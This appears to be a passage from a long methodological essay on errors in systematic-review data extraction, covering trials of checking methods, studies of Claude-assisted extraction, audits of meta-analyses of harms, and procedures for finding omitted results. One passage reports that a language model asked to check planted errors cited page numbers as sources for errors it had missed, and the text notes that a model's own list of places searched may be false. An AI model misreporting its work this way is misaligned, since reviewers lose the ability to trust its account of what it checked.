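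The methodological review *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* reports that independent extraction took 49 minutes longer on average than checking, and that the choice of method hardly changed the pooled results of six meta-analyses. The review attributes most of the difference in errors between the methods to inaccurate items. This is a little surprising, because an independent extractor doesn't see the first person's form and should have the greatest advantage in finding omissions. But the difference in inaccuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.308). The reference standard was also one reviewer's extraction, verified by a statistician, so it may have lacked some of the same items as the forms.

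A larger trial followed, reported in *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019). It tested the Data Abstraction Assistant, a program that shows the article beside the form and lets the extractor flag the passage each item came from. Tianjing Li (2025) describes the design in *Develop, Test, and Disseminate a New Technology to Modernize Data Abstraction*. Fifty-two people worked in 26 pairs, each with a more and a less experienced member. Every pair extracted data from six articles, two by each of three methods, in random order. In two methods, the less experienced member filled in the form and the more experienced one checked it, with the flags in one method and without them in the other. In the third, both members extracted the data independently. A typical form had about 120 items. Two experienced reviewers prepared the answer key.

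| Method | Items with errors | Time per article, compared with independent extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Checker, no flags | 16% | about 66 minutes less |
| Checker, with flags | 17% | 46 minutes less |
| Two independent extractors | 15% | |

Independent extraction took much longer and was at best slightly more accurate. The flags did not reduce errors either. The odds of an error were 8% higher with flags than without (confidence interval: 1% lower to 17% higher).

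The result for the flags matters because many newer tools also link each value to its source, often with a quotation. A flag makes a displayed value easier to verify, but an item that the first person overlooked has no flag. Flags could therefore have reduced wrong values while drawing attention away from omissions, leaving the total unchanged. The overall error rates can't confirm or rule this out, because *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* counts both omitted and incorrect items as errors. The trial's data files have been public since December 2025, so someone may now be able to count the two separately.

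Neither trial's published error rates show how many mistakes were on the forms before the check. In ranges Gartlehner collected from several studies, 34% to 36% of items had errors when one person worked alone, and 16% to 24% did when a second person verified the data. This suggests that a checker removes roughly a third to a half of the errors, but the two ranges come partly from different studies, with different forms and people.

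### Errors before and after a check

Zhu and colleagues measured errors at both stages. (The final version has the same title but is cited as Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025).) They recruited 100 graduate students in medicine and health sciences at three Chinese centres, nearly all of whom extracted data from 20 randomised trials. The students needed only four numbers from each trial: the number of participants in each of the two groups and how many in each group had a particular harm. In ten trials the harm was diarrhoea after taking amoxicillin, and in the other ten it was infection after surgery for a broken wrist.

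The researchers then formed 43 pairs. The members of each pair compared their forms, marked every disagreement and talked until they agreed on one set of data. The share of numbers with an error fell from 35.2% to 22.4%. The researchers also divided the errors into two types and counted how many trials had each.

| Result for a trial | One student | After the pair's check | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
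| Numerical error | 52.1% | 29.5% | −43% |
| Mismatching error | 10.2% | 12.7% | +25% |
| No error | 37.7% | 57.8% | |

Zhu and colleagues suspect that the students concentrated on whether a number was correct and paid little attention to which group it belonged to. The wrong mean age on the knee trial form is an error of this kind.

The apparent increase in mismatching errors could also come from how the trials were labelled. The three rows add up to 100%, so each trial seems to have received only one label. If a trial had both types of error and the pair fixed only the numerical one, the trial would move from the first row to the second even though no one had made a new mistake.

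Both types are wrong values, so the study can't compare wrong values with omissions. The students also had little opportunity to overlook a result, because the form named the harm in advance and had a box for each number. Both students had already extracted the data, so they could look for errors where their values disagreed. A person who checks a machine's form without first extracting the data doesn't have these disagreements as a guide.

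### Six reviews with Claude

Gartlehner and colleagues' 2025 study is the fullest comparison of people checking a language model's extractions with people checking each other's. The researchers ran it within six ongoing reviews, on subjects ranging from bereavement care to nerve blocks for pain after chest surgery. It covered 63 studies and 9,341 data items.

Each review team defined the items it needed, and two separate teams then extracted them. In the human-only team, one investigator extracted the data and another checked them. In the AI-assisted team, someone wrote the prompts, Claude filled in the form, and a person checked it. Gartlehner describes the checker's task in both teams as validating both completeness and accuracy, so an instruction to check only what was on the form can't explain the omissions that remained.

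Adjudicators then compared the two forms without knowing which team had produced which. Where the forms differed, the first adjudicator consulted the article, decided who was wrong and rated how serious the error was. A second adjudicator reviewed these decisions, and a third settled any disagreement. A major error was one that could lead to a false conclusion if nobody corrected it.

| Measure | AI-assisted | Human-only |
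|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Recall | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision, as reported | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Misallocated data | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Incorrect calculations | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The last three error types are wrong values, and they add up to 3.3% in both columns, so nearly all the advantage of the AI-assisted forms in this breakdown comes from fewer omissions. Omissions made up 63% of the classified errors on the AI-assisted forms and 66% on the human-only forms. Forms that a person has checked apparently tend to have more omissions than wrong values, whether a machine or another person filled them in.

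The overall saving was 41 minutes, but results varied considerably between reviews. The median time per study fell from 113 to 45 minutes for the tobacco review but rose from 60 to 85 minutes for the nerve block review. The researchers found it hard to track time consistently.

The difference in accuracy is less certain than it appears from the published figures. The confidence interval for the AI-assisted forms, 90.4% to 91.6%, is almost exactly the interval obtained by treating all 9,341 items as independent. But one person checked many of the items, and mistakes within a study are often related. Seven studies of behavioural counselling supplied more than a third of the items. In preliminary results from two of the reviews, AI-assisted forms had errors in 5.5% of items in one review and 13.6% in the other, compared with 6.5% and 15.4% for human-only forms. The error rate depended far more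 on the subject of the review than on the method. The two teams also had different members, so some of the difference between methods could come from their skill.

The two teams' forms disagreed on 22.8% of items. Since the error rates for the two methods add up to 20.0%, the forms differed on at least 2.8% of items even though neither was wrong. For example, one team might report results for everyone who started the trial, while the other reported results only for those who followed the treatment as planned. The reviewers' definitions sometimes allowed either reading.

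Because adjudicators looked at the article only when the forms differed, the true number of omissions is probably higher for both methods.

Research on AI-written medical notes shows how much error counts can depend on how reviewers look for errors. *One note in three* (2026) reports that omissions made up 23.1% of the errors its review panel confirmed, a smaller share than in the earlier studies it lists. The panel confirmed 6.1% of suspected omissions and 24.6% of suspected fabrications. If it had confirmed both at the higher rate, omissions would have been the largest category. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study by Bergman and colleagues in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer reported errors in 24.4% of the same notes. A count of missing items in extracted data also depends on how hard the adjudicators search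 and how strictly they define an omission.

### What the machine got wrong before the check

The 5.5% and 3.3% in Gartlehner and colleagues' study are what remained after checking. Their published summary and Gartlehner's presentations don't give the numbers of omissions and wrong values before the check.

The numbers matter a great deal, as a short calculation shows. In the notation of the knee trial, *M* is the number of omissions before the check and *W* the number of wrong values, while *d*<sub>m</sub> and *d*<sub>w</sub> are the chances of catching each. If the checker adds no new errors, then

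(1 − *d*<sub>m</sub>) / (1 − *d*<sub>w</sub>) = (omissions left / wrong values left) ÷ (*M* / *W*)

The left side is the chance that an omission survives the check divided by the chance that a wrong value does. If it is above 1, checkers miss omissions more often than wrong values. On the AI-assisted forms, the ratio of omissions to wrong values after checking was 5.5 to 3.3, or about 1.7. The ratio before checking is unknown, but accuracy studies of other models give an idea of how much it could vary.

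| Assumed mix of errors before the check | *M* / *W* | Survival of omissions relative to wrong values |
|---|---|---|
| As in the benchmark by Li, Mathrani and Susnjak | 7.1 | 0.2 |
| Same as after the check | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| As in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* | 0.4 | 3.9 |

(For this calculation, vague and incomplete answers count as wrong values.)

The checkers were about four times as likely to miss a wrong value as an omission if Claude's errors resembled those in the first row, and the reverse if they resembled those in the last row. The finished forms are compatible with both possibilities. Neither row's mix of errors is an estimate for the six reviews, because the models, forms and studies were different.

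The same researchers' earlier test of Claude 2 doesn't solve the problem either. The model left out 2.5% of the items in that test, while 5.5% were still missing from the checked forms in the six reviews. This difference is much more likely to come from easier items in the earlier test than from checking creating omissions.

### How to calculate separate detection rates

Researchers can measure the two detection rates by saving the form before and after the check and comparing both versions with a good reference standard. The detection rate for omissions is the number of missing items the checker filled in correctly, divided by the number missing at the start. The detection rate for wrong values is the number corrected, divided by the number wrong at the start.

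The change in the total number of errors doesn't show how many the checker caught, because checking can also introduce errors. Suppose the checker of the knee trial form corrects two of the three wrong values but changes a correct value to a wrong one. The form now has two wrong values, so the total has fallen by a third, although the checker caught two-thirds of the original errors. Among Zhu and colleagues' students, mismatching errors rose by 25%, which would give an impossible negative detection rate if detection were calculated from the totals.

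No published trial of people checking machine-extracted study data seems to report separate detection rates for omissions and wrong values. Several studies provide some of the needed evidence.

In *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials*, three reviewers tested ExaCT, an extraction program that predates language models and finds relevant text in trial reports. They first extracted and verified data by hand, then judged the program's output for the same trials against their own data. Finally, to measure time saved, each reviewer worked with the program's output on 25 trials they had not yet seen. Each reviewer therefore judged the output and worked from it on different trials.

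*OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)* reports the accuracy of an AI tool alone and of people using it to extract data from eye patients' records. On basic items such as the date of surgery, the error rate was 3.5% for the tool alone and 1.1% for people using it. On advanced items such as complications after surgery, the rates were 7.4% and 4.4%. If the people started from the same output, they removed a net 69% of the errors on basic items but only 40% on advanced ones. That fits the idea that people check less successfully when the evidence is spread through a long record. The error rates don't separate omissions, such as a missed complication, from commissions, such as an invented one.

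*Planted errors.* Researchers can also plant errors on a form so that they know in advance what is wrong with it. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) reversed the usual roles and gave a model a human extraction to check. The researchers inserted ten wrong publication dates, seven wrong study objectives and four passages of irrelevant text, and swapped entries so that another 40 cells were wrong. The model caught one date and one irrelevant passage, or 2 of the 61 errors. For some of the errors it missed, it cited a page number as the source. All the errors were wrong values rather than omissions, and a person might catch many more of them. The same method would work for human checkers if the researchers also deleted some rows to test for omissions.

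Elicit, which sells extraction software, cites a randomised trial in which 1.0% of its tool's 5,100 data points were invented, the same rate as for experienced reviewers. This rate doesn't count other kinds of wrong values, and a tool could keep it low by leaving out doubtful values.

The most promising study is the 2026 protocol for 100 trials in children, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*. The researchers will keep Claude's output from before the human check because they also want to test whether the model can correct its own errors. However, their planned analysis would leave out most of the errors that checkers catch and keep the ones they miss, because an adjudicator will prepare reference answers only for items on which the AI-assisted and human-only teams still disagree after checking. If a checker finds a result that Claude left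 out, the two teams will usually agree on it, and the adjudicator won't examine that item.

The researchers could fix this fairly easily by comparing Claude's original output with the agreed answers as well as the adjudicated ones. They would also need to separate omissions from wrong values, since their definition of a false negative includes both.

Such a study would need about 93 errors of each kind to distinguish a detection rate of 30% from one of 50%, by the usual formula for 80% power. It would need more in practice, because errors in data from the same study or by the same checker aren't independent. But more than 500 omissions remained on the AI-assisted forms in Gartlehner and colleagues' study, so a study of that size would probably have enough.

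Even reliable detection rates wouldn't explain why checkers miss omissions, because a machine may mainly leave out results that people also find hard to see. But they would show how well checkers catch a particular machine's errors, which is what a review team mainly needs to know.

### The case for AI-assisted extraction

A team deciding whether to use a language model can reasonably care more about the finished form than about detection rates. In Gartlehner and colleagues' study, AI-assisted forms had slightly fewer missing items than human-only forms (5.5% versus 6.5%), no more wrong values, and about as many major errors, and they took less time. On this evidence, missing items are not a reason to prefer the human-only method.

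The results also limit how much harm automation bias could have done overall. If checkers searched less carefully because a machine had filled in the form, Claude must have found enough results to make up for it. Similarly, the aid in the flight simulator raised the students' total score even though it caused them to miss some events.

Machines can also find information that people overlook. In the study of eye patients' records, people who used the tool were 97.1% accurate, compared with 82.3% for people working without it. Those without the tool struggled most with complications and other items that required them to piece together evidence. In 77.8% of cases where the tool and the first human review differed on complications, the tool had correctly identified something the person missed. People most often overlooked results when a patient had made many visits. Such records are much like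 a trial report with several follow-up times and a long supplement.

However, Gartlehner and colleagues compared the AI-assisted forms with one extractor and a checker, not with the two independent extractors that Cochrane asks for with outcome data. In Buscemi and colleagues' study, independent extraction had an error rate 3.2 percentage points lower than extraction with a checker, and in the Data Abstraction Assistant trial the difference was about one point. The AI-assisted method's two-point advantage over extraction with a checker falls between these, so it isn't clear whether AI-assisted or independent extraction would be more accurate in a direct comparison. Replacing one of the two independent extractors with a model, while the other still works from a blank form, would be different from both methods.

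The errors may also be concentrated in a few outcomes, which the averages would not show. Two people are unlikely to miss the same outcome in all 20 studies of a review, but a model given one badly worded prompt might. A loss of 5.5% could mean a few scattered gaps in every outcome, or a single outcome almost entirely missing. The published breakdown is by type of error, not type of data, so it doesn't show whether the missing items were mostly minor details, harms or late follow-up results.

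## Audits of published reviews: what missed data do to conclusions

Researchers audit published reviews to find out how extraction errors affect the reviews' conclusions. They compare the numbers in each review with the trial reports and repeat its meta-analysis, the calculation that combines the trials' results into one estimate.

### An audit of adverse-event data

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, audited 201 reviews of harms from 2015 to 2020. The reviews contained 829 meta-analyses with data from 10,386 trials. For each trial, a review gave the size of both groups and the number of people in each who had the adverse event. The auditors looked for the same numbers in the trial's publications, supplements and registry record, and on drug companies' websites.

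The data for 1,762 trials (17.0%) could not be reproduced. Since one bad entry is enough to affect a meta-analysis, 66.8% of the meta-analyses contained an error, and 85.1% of the reviews included at least one of these.

| Type of error | Trials | Share of errors | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 867 | 49.2% | The number was incorrect |
| Ambiguous | 526 | 29.9% | The number appeared in no source, and the review didn't explain where it came from |
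| Zero assumption | 221 | 12.5% | The trial didn't report the outcome, and the reviewers entered zero events |
| Misidentification | 115 | 6.5% | The reviewers left out a trial that reported the outcome, included an ineligible one, or counted a trial twice |
| Mismatching | 33 | 1.9% | The numbers were correct but in the wrong group |

Some of the numerical errors were large. One review reported 482 cases of heart failure in a trial group that had 68. The 482 were people who had stopped treatment because of its toxicity.

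The audit counted omissions only under misidentification, so they made up at most 6.5% of the errors, compared with about five in eight on the checked forms in Gartlehner and colleagues' study. The audit's design probably explains much of this difference. The auditors started from numbers in published meta-analyses, which is a good way to find wrong values but would miss a harm that reviewers had overlooked in every trial, because there would be no meta-analysis of it to audit.

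To measure the effect on conclusions, Xu and colleagues corrected the data and recalculated 288 meta-analyses. They left out meta-analyses with ambiguous errors, because nobody could tell what the correct numbers were. The estimate changed by at least 20% in 37 meta-analyses (12.8%) and by at least 50% in 13. It changed direction in 10 (3.5%) and gained or lost statistical significance in 19 (6.6%).

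Correcting the data raised the estimate in 26 of the 37 meta-analyses whose estimates changed by at least 20%, so the larger errors had more often understated harm than exaggerated it. However, eight of the ten estimates that changed direction went from apparent harm to apparent benefit. These results mostly concern wrong values, since 200 of the 288 meta-analyses had only numerical errors and 16 had only misidentification errors.

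About 83% of the reviews reported two data extractors. Reviews that reported double extraction or a check had about the same odds of error as the others (odds ratio 0.9), but the confidence interval, 0.3 to 2.5, is too wide to rule out a large benefit. The auditors saw only the published numbers, so they couldn't tell how many errors the reviewers had caught earlier or how they missed the rest.

### Silence entered as zero

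In one zero-assumption error, a meta-analysis of severe infections included a trial whose report mentioned no infections that met the review's definition. The reviewers entered zero infections for both groups, an invented value that looks like an ordinary result.

A checker would have trouble catching a zero that should be "not reported". Searching the whole trial report for severe infections turns up nothing, which seems to confirm the zero. The checker has to notice that the investigators never stated that there were no severe infections.

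The assumption that an unreported count is zero is sometimes right. *Assessing the Completeness of Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (2026) compares journal articles on 92 knee replacement trials with the trials' records on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. In 37 trials, the article didn't report how many patients had serious adverse events, and the registry listed the number as zero.

Assuming zero when an article doesn't mention deaths is riskier where patients are very ill. Strikić and Pranić (2026), in *Evaluation of consistency in adverse event reporting between trial registry and publications*, also compared registry records with published articles, for 68 trials of COVID-19 drugs. Fourteen articles omitted deaths altogether. The registry recorded zero deaths for 21 trials, while 12 articles reported zero. If those 12 trials also had zero deaths in the registry, only nine other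 trials did, so at least five of the 14 articles that omitted deaths were about trials in which somebody died. A reviewer who entered zero for those trials would have been wrong. Strikić and Pranić counted an event as absent only if the source explicitly reported zero, which seems the safer rule.

### Newer audits and reviews that used AI

*Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) used a method better suited to finding omissions. Two experienced researchers received the articles that ten reviews had included or excluded, but not the reviews' results. They decided which articles belonged in each review's first meta-analysis, extracted the data themselves and calculated the result.

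Eight of the ten results initially differed from the original by more than 10%, either in the estimate or in the width of its confidence interval. After the researchers saw the original reviews and corrected their own mistakes, five still differed by that much. None of the five differed in direction or statistical significance, although two of the ten did when the researchers varied some uncertain data.

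Omissions seem to have been rare in these reviews. The researchers finally judged that only one of the 185 articles had been wrongly left out of a meta-analysis. They attributed three of 27 differences in the extracted data to the original reviewers' errors. Seven arose because the reviewers didn't explain which of several results they had chosen, and most of the others came from software or from reading numbers off graphs. But Hamilton and colleagues had selected well-reported reviews with small meta-analyses, and looked only at the first analysis in each, which is probably the one that reviewers check most carefully.

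Repeating the calculation alone is a much weaker test. Nguyen, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions*, tried to recalculate 121 meta-analyses from the reviews' own data and closely reproduced 104. They did not compare the data with the trial reports, and a meta-analysis that lacks half its trials can still be reproduced exactly.

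All these audits cover reviews from 2020 or earlier, before reviewers could use current language models. Hamilton and colleagues call for audits of AI-supported reviews, and *Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews* (2026) is a protocol for a study of their quality. A review can follow good methods and still omit a trial's data on harms, so a quality rating would not replace extracting the data again.

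The evidence so far comes mainly from reviewers who checked their own AI tools. In *An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)* (2026), two people examined 1,075 fields from 25 of the 220 included reviews and judged 92.8% of them accurate. That figure doesn't separate missing items from wrong ones. In *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes* (2026), the reviewers disagreed with the tool's draft on about 0.9% of fields. Those fields affected three of the 15 studies, so even a very low error rate per field can affect a fifth of the studies.

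### Results that trial authors never published

A result may be absent from a review because the reviewers overlooked it, or because the trial's investigators never published it. Investigators sometimes choose which outcomes to publish based on the results, which is called selective outcome reporting. *Selective reporting bias of harm outcomes within studies* (Saini, Loke and colleagues, 2014) quotes one investigator who had seen more harm in the treated group and "ditched it because we weren't expecting it".

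Saini and colleagues took 100 reviews, chose the most important harm in each, and went back to the studies whose data on that harm were missing or incomplete in the review. Kirkham, Dwan and colleagues had done the same for the main outcomes of 283 Cochrane reviews in *The impact of outcome reporting bias in randomised controlled trials* (2010). Together, the two projects show how often each cause accounted for the missing or incomplete data.

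| | Main outcome (Kirkham and colleagues) | Main harm (Saini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that reported the result in full | 1,774 | 785 |
| Full results that the review missed | 118 (7%) | 93 (12%) |
| Studies that didn't report the result in full | 712 | 393 |
| Of these, studies suspected of selective reporting | 359 (50%) | 248 (63%) |
| Reviewers' share of all the gaps | 14% | 19% |

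(The calculation for main outcomes excludes 59 trials whose results the reviewers left out for other reasons.)

Most gaps in a review therefore come from the trial reports, and better extraction can't fill them. But reviewers also missed many published results. The 7% and 12% are close to the 8.7% of trials in which Xu and colleagues found an incorrect or mismatched number. The samples differ too much for a precise comparison, but omissions don't look rare when auditors search for them.

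Reviewers seem to miss harms more often than main outcomes, although Saini and colleagues' sample also included non-randomised studies. Of the 93 harm results the reviews missed, 44 were statements that no harm had occurred. Reviewers therefore also leave out zeros that investigators did report, which is the opposite of the zero-assumption error.

A reader usually can't tell an overlooked result from an unpublished one. Suppose the trial of exercise for knee pain is missing from a review's analysis of falls. The investigators may never have counted falls, or they may have counted them but not published the number, or published it in a supplement that the reviewers didn't open. In each case the analysis has one trial fewer, and the reviewers may write that the trial had "no data on falls". To find out which happened, someone has to read the trial report and its supplement, and perhaps ask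 the investigators.

If a review excludes the whole trial for having no relevant outcome data, the gap is even harder to find. Under Cochrane's guidance, as described in *The art and science of study identification* (2016), reviewers should exclude a study on these grounds only after making sure that its investigators did not measure the outcome. Saini and colleagues could fully assess only 86 of 173 reviews devoted to adverse events, because the rest didn't identify the studies they had excluded for lack of data.

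Journal articles also contain much less about harms than other records of the same trials. Golder, Loke and colleagues (2016), in *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies*, reviewed 28 comparisons of published and unpublished data. In studies that matched the two versions of a trial, a median of 46% of published documents had information on adverse events, compared with 95% of unpublished ones. Someone who relied on the published versions would have missed a median of 64% of the events (range 43% to 100%).

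Registries also have gaps. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* (2026) reports that the number of patients with serious adverse events differed between registry and article in 21 of 45 trials. The number was higher in the registry for 12 of these trials and in the article for nine.

### Three trials and one missing table

An invented example shows how much an omission can matter. Three trials compare a new drug with a control treatment and count the people who have a serious adverse event.

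| Trial | Treated group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 500 | 2 of 500 |
| B | 3 of 400 | 3 of 400 |
| C | 14 of 600 | 4 of 600 |

The reviewers want the risk ratio, which is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the control group. A common way to combine trials is the Mantel-Haenszel method:

risk ratio = Σ(*a* × *n*<sub>0</sub> / *N*) ÷ Σ(*c* × *n*<sub>1</sub> / *N*)

Here *a* and *c* are the numbers of people with an event in the treated and control groups, *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>0</sub> are the sizes of those groups, and *N* is the size of the whole trial. Each trial in the example has two groups of equal size, so the sizes cancel and the ratio is 21 events divided by 9, or 2.33.

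| Data in the analysis | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Crude risk in the treated groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three trials, correctly extracted | 2.33 | 1.07 to 5.08 | 1.40% |
| Trial C never extracted | 1.40 | 0.45 to 4.39 | 0.78% |
| Trial C entered as zero events in both groups | 1.40 | 0.45 to 4.39 | 0.47% |
| 41 typed instead of 14 for trial C | 5.33 | 2.63 to 10.83 | 3.20% |
| 4 typed instead of 14 for trial C | 1.22 | 0.51 to 2.94 | 0.73% |

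With all the data, the drug appears to more than double the risk. If nobody extracts trial C's table, the interval runs from less than half to more than four times the risk. The reviewers would probably report no significant difference in serious adverse events, and many readers would take that to mean the drug is safe.

Entering trial C as zero doesn't change the ratio any further, because the method gives no weight to a trial without events. Some software adds half an event to each empty group, which would lower the ratio to 1.36. Xu and colleagues expect zero assumptions to pull results towards no difference in this way. But even when the ratio stays the same, the false zeros add 1,200 people who seem unharmed. With the full data, the drug causes an estimated 8 extra serious events per 1,000 people treated. The estimate falls to 2.2 if trial C is missing and 1.3 if it is entered as zero.

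Typing 41 instead of 14 distorts the ratio badly, but a careful reader would probably check the number, because it implies that 6.8% of trial C's treated group had a serious event, when the figure was below 1% in the other two trials. Typing 4 produces a number that looks ordinary. Such an error can be as hard to notice as an omission and do more damage. The ratio falls further than if trial C were missing, and the interval is narrower, so the false result also seems more certain.

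### Bias or a wider interval

Omissions bias a pooled estimate if the chance of a result going missing depends on what the result is. Otherwise, they mainly make the estimate less precise. Without trial A, for example, the risk ratio is 2.43, close to the full result, with a slightly wider interval of 1.01 to 5.83. Without trial B, it is 3.00. If reviewers were equally likely to omit any one of the three trials, their risk ratios would average about 2.3. A single review could still be far off, as the one without trial C is, but such errors would not consistently favour the drug or the control.

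Selective reporting causes bias because investigators decide what to publish after seeing the results. Kirkham and colleagues estimated how large this bias could be for main outcomes. Of 42 meta-analyses with statistically significant results, eight (19%) lost significance after adjustment, and 11 (26%) would have overestimated the treatment's effect by at least 20%. They calculated the largest bias that the missing results could plausibly cause, so the actual bias may be smaller.

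For harms, the evidence points more towards a loss of precision. Golder and colleagues found 20 meta-analyses calculated both with and without unpublished data. Adding the unpublished data narrowed the confidence interval in 15 of them. Three results became statistically significant, and one lost significance. Golder and colleagues warn against concluding that unpublished data rarely matter, because these were only 20 of the thousands of meta-analyses of harms.

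The effect of missing events also depends on which groups they are missing from. If every article left out half the events in both groups, the risk ratio would stay at 2.33, but the treated group's apparent risk would fall from 1.40% to 0.70%. A review can therefore report an accurate risk ratio while badly understating how common a harm is.

Losing events from only one group does bias the ratio. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* (2024) compares registry records with articles for eight studies of psychotherapy with the drug MDMA. The registry listed 13 serious adverse events and the articles listed nine. All four missing events were in people who had received MDMA. They included a broken collarbone and the spread of a cancer, which the drug probably didn't cause, but also suicidal behaviour. In the invented example, losing four events from trial C's treated group would reduce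 the risk ratio to 1.89, with an interval of 0.84 to 4.22, which would no longer be statistically significant.

A language model's omissions may depend on the results, even though the model has no motive to hide a harm. Models seem to miss more in papers with many results, and a drug that causes many kinds of harm needs a longer table, so models would tend to miss more data on the more harmful drugs. On the other hand, investigators may discuss a striking harm in the main article and leave the unremarkable ones to a supplement. A model given only the article would make the drug look worse than it is. Auditors could tell which tendency is stronger by comparing the results a model missed with those it extracted from the same trials.

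## Procedures for finding missing data, and how well they have been tested

Many extraction tools show a quotation from the study report beside each value, which makes wrong values easier to catch. Software can check whether the quoted words occur in the report. *ReviewPilot* (2026) describes an extraction system evaluated partly in this way. About 70% of the system's answers fully matched the reference standard and came with at least one passage that the software could find in the paper. When the same models worked from a single prompt, the figure was 53% to 56%. But a genuine passage may not support the value beside it, so a person still has to read it.

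Quotations do little to help a checker find data that the machine omitted, because an omitted value has no quotation. The checker needs to start from the report or from some other list of what the form should contain.

### Listing the results before seeing the form

In the most direct procedure, the checker reads the report and its supplements without seeing the form the machine filled in. They write one line for each result the review might need, giving the outcome, the group, the time point and the page, but not the numbers. They then open the form and look for a match for each line. If a line has no match, either the machine missed that result or the review doesn't need it.

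For the knee trial, the list might include "pain, twelve months, page 9", and the checker would then see that this entry is missing from the form. Entries on the form but not on the list would show what the checker overlooked, so after a few reports the team would know how far to trust its lists.

The procedure can reveal unexpected harms, false "not reported" entries and missing main outcomes. It requires reading every report in full, which is much of the work the software was supposed to save. Searching the PDF for likely words is faster, but a search for "falls" won't find "two participants fell". Li, Higgins and Deeks, in the Cochrane handbook, warn against replacing reading with searching, because reports use different terms for the same thing.

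The best evidence for listing a study's data before looking at the machine's entries comes from mammography. People who searched before seeing the computer's marks found more of the unmarked cancers but fewer of the marked ones. This drawback is smaller for people checking extracted data, because they still go through the machine's entries after searching.

Li, Higgins and Deeks also suggest recording the names of all the outcomes a trial measured, but their purpose is to judge whether the investigators left out results. A team that already keeps such a list could also use it to check the machine's form, provided that a person makes the list without seeing the form.

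### Protocols, registrations and supplements

Checkers can also find gaps by comparing the form with documents that list what it should contain. They can go through the review protocol item by item and search the report for anything that has no entry on the form. This takes little time and covers main outcomes well, but it can't reveal a harm that nobody expected.

The trial's registration lists what the investigators planned to measure, and sometimes their results. If the registration of the knee trial includes falls and the form does not, the checker looks for falls in the article and the supplement. If the number of falls is there, the machine omitted it. If it isn't, the investigators may never have published it, and the reviewers can take it from the registry, if it is posted there, or ask the investigators for it.

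Li, Higgins and Deeks note that registrations are available mainly for newer trials, can be out of date, and may list only harms that affected more than a certain share of participants, such as 5%. Harms that participants mention spontaneously are a particular problem because investigators can't specify them in advance. Clinical study reports, which companies prepare for regulators, contain much more about harms, but they can run to thousands of pages and take a long time to obtain.

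To find missing supplements, the checker can search the article for every mention of an appendix, additional file or companion paper, and check whether the model received each one. This takes a few minutes and would have revealed the missing supplement in the knee trial before anyone checked any values.

Checkers have good reason to look at registrations and supplements, because the audits of published reviews show that these often report harms missing from the article. The audits don't show how many machine omissions a checker would find there.

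### A second extraction of harms and subgroups

The reviewers could also have a second person extract only the adverse events and subgroup results, which a protocol is least likely to list in full. This person would fill in a blank form without seeing the machine's answers. The team would then compare the two forms and return to the report wherever they differ.

In the Data Abstraction Assistant trial, independent extraction took about 66 minutes longer per article than checking, for forms of about 120 items. If a quarter of the items were harms and subgroup results, and time depended only on the number of items, having a second person extract only those items would add roughly 16 minutes per article. The real figure is probably higher, because the second person has to read the supplement however few items they need.

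Independent extraction is the best-tested of these procedures and was slightly more accurate than checking, but the trials applied it to whole forms filled in by people rather than by machines. Restricting it to harms and subgroups rests on a reasonable guess that it would help most there.

### Places searched and passages unused

The team can require a list of the places searched with each "not reported" entry, for example "main article and all tables read; supplementary file 2 not available". Li, Higgins and Deeks ask reviewers to record where they found each item, and this rule would have them also record where they looked for items they did not find.

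If the model writes the list of places itself, the list may be false. In the study where researchers planted errors for a model to catch, the model cited page numbers for some of the errors it had missed. A log kept by the software is more reliable because it records which files and pages the model received. The log would show, for example, that the model never received the paragraph on pain at twelve months, but not whether the model made proper use of a paragraph it did receive.

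The software can also show which parts of the report contributed nothing to the form. Many tools already link each value to its location, so they could shade every passage and table row with a linked value, and the checker would then read the unshaded parts. Shading whole tables would be too coarse. In the lung cancer trial from which a model extracted 10 of 12 subgroup rows, the two missed rows would have been shaded along with the rest of the table.

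Most unshaded text will be irrelevant, such as the introduction and any results the review doesn't need. Sorting through it could use up the checker's attention, as can happen with false marks on mammograms. Marking only the results section, tables and supplements would reduce this problem.

The table shows which of the five missing items in the knee trial each procedure could reveal, and what kind of evidence supports it.

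| Procedure | Missing items it could reveal | Main cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing results first | Pain at twelve months, the result for over-65s, falls | Full reading of each report | Experiments on related tasks |
| Comparing with the review protocol | Pain at twelve months, withdrawals, funding | A few minutes per form | Plausible |
| Comparing with registration and supplements | Falls, perhaps pain at twelve months | Finding and matching the records | Audits show that the sources differ |
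| Second extraction of harms and subgroups | Falls, the result for over-65s | A second reader's time | Trials on whole forms |
| Naming the places searched | Falls, by showing that nobody supplied the supplement | Small if software keeps the log | Plausible |
| Marking unused passages | Everything except the falls | Reading much irrelevant text | Plausible |

A team can test any of these procedures itself by planting omissions in a few forms.

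### A second model as the checker

A second language model could check the form against the report for missing data at very little cost, but early tests suggested that models are much worse at noticing missing text than added text.

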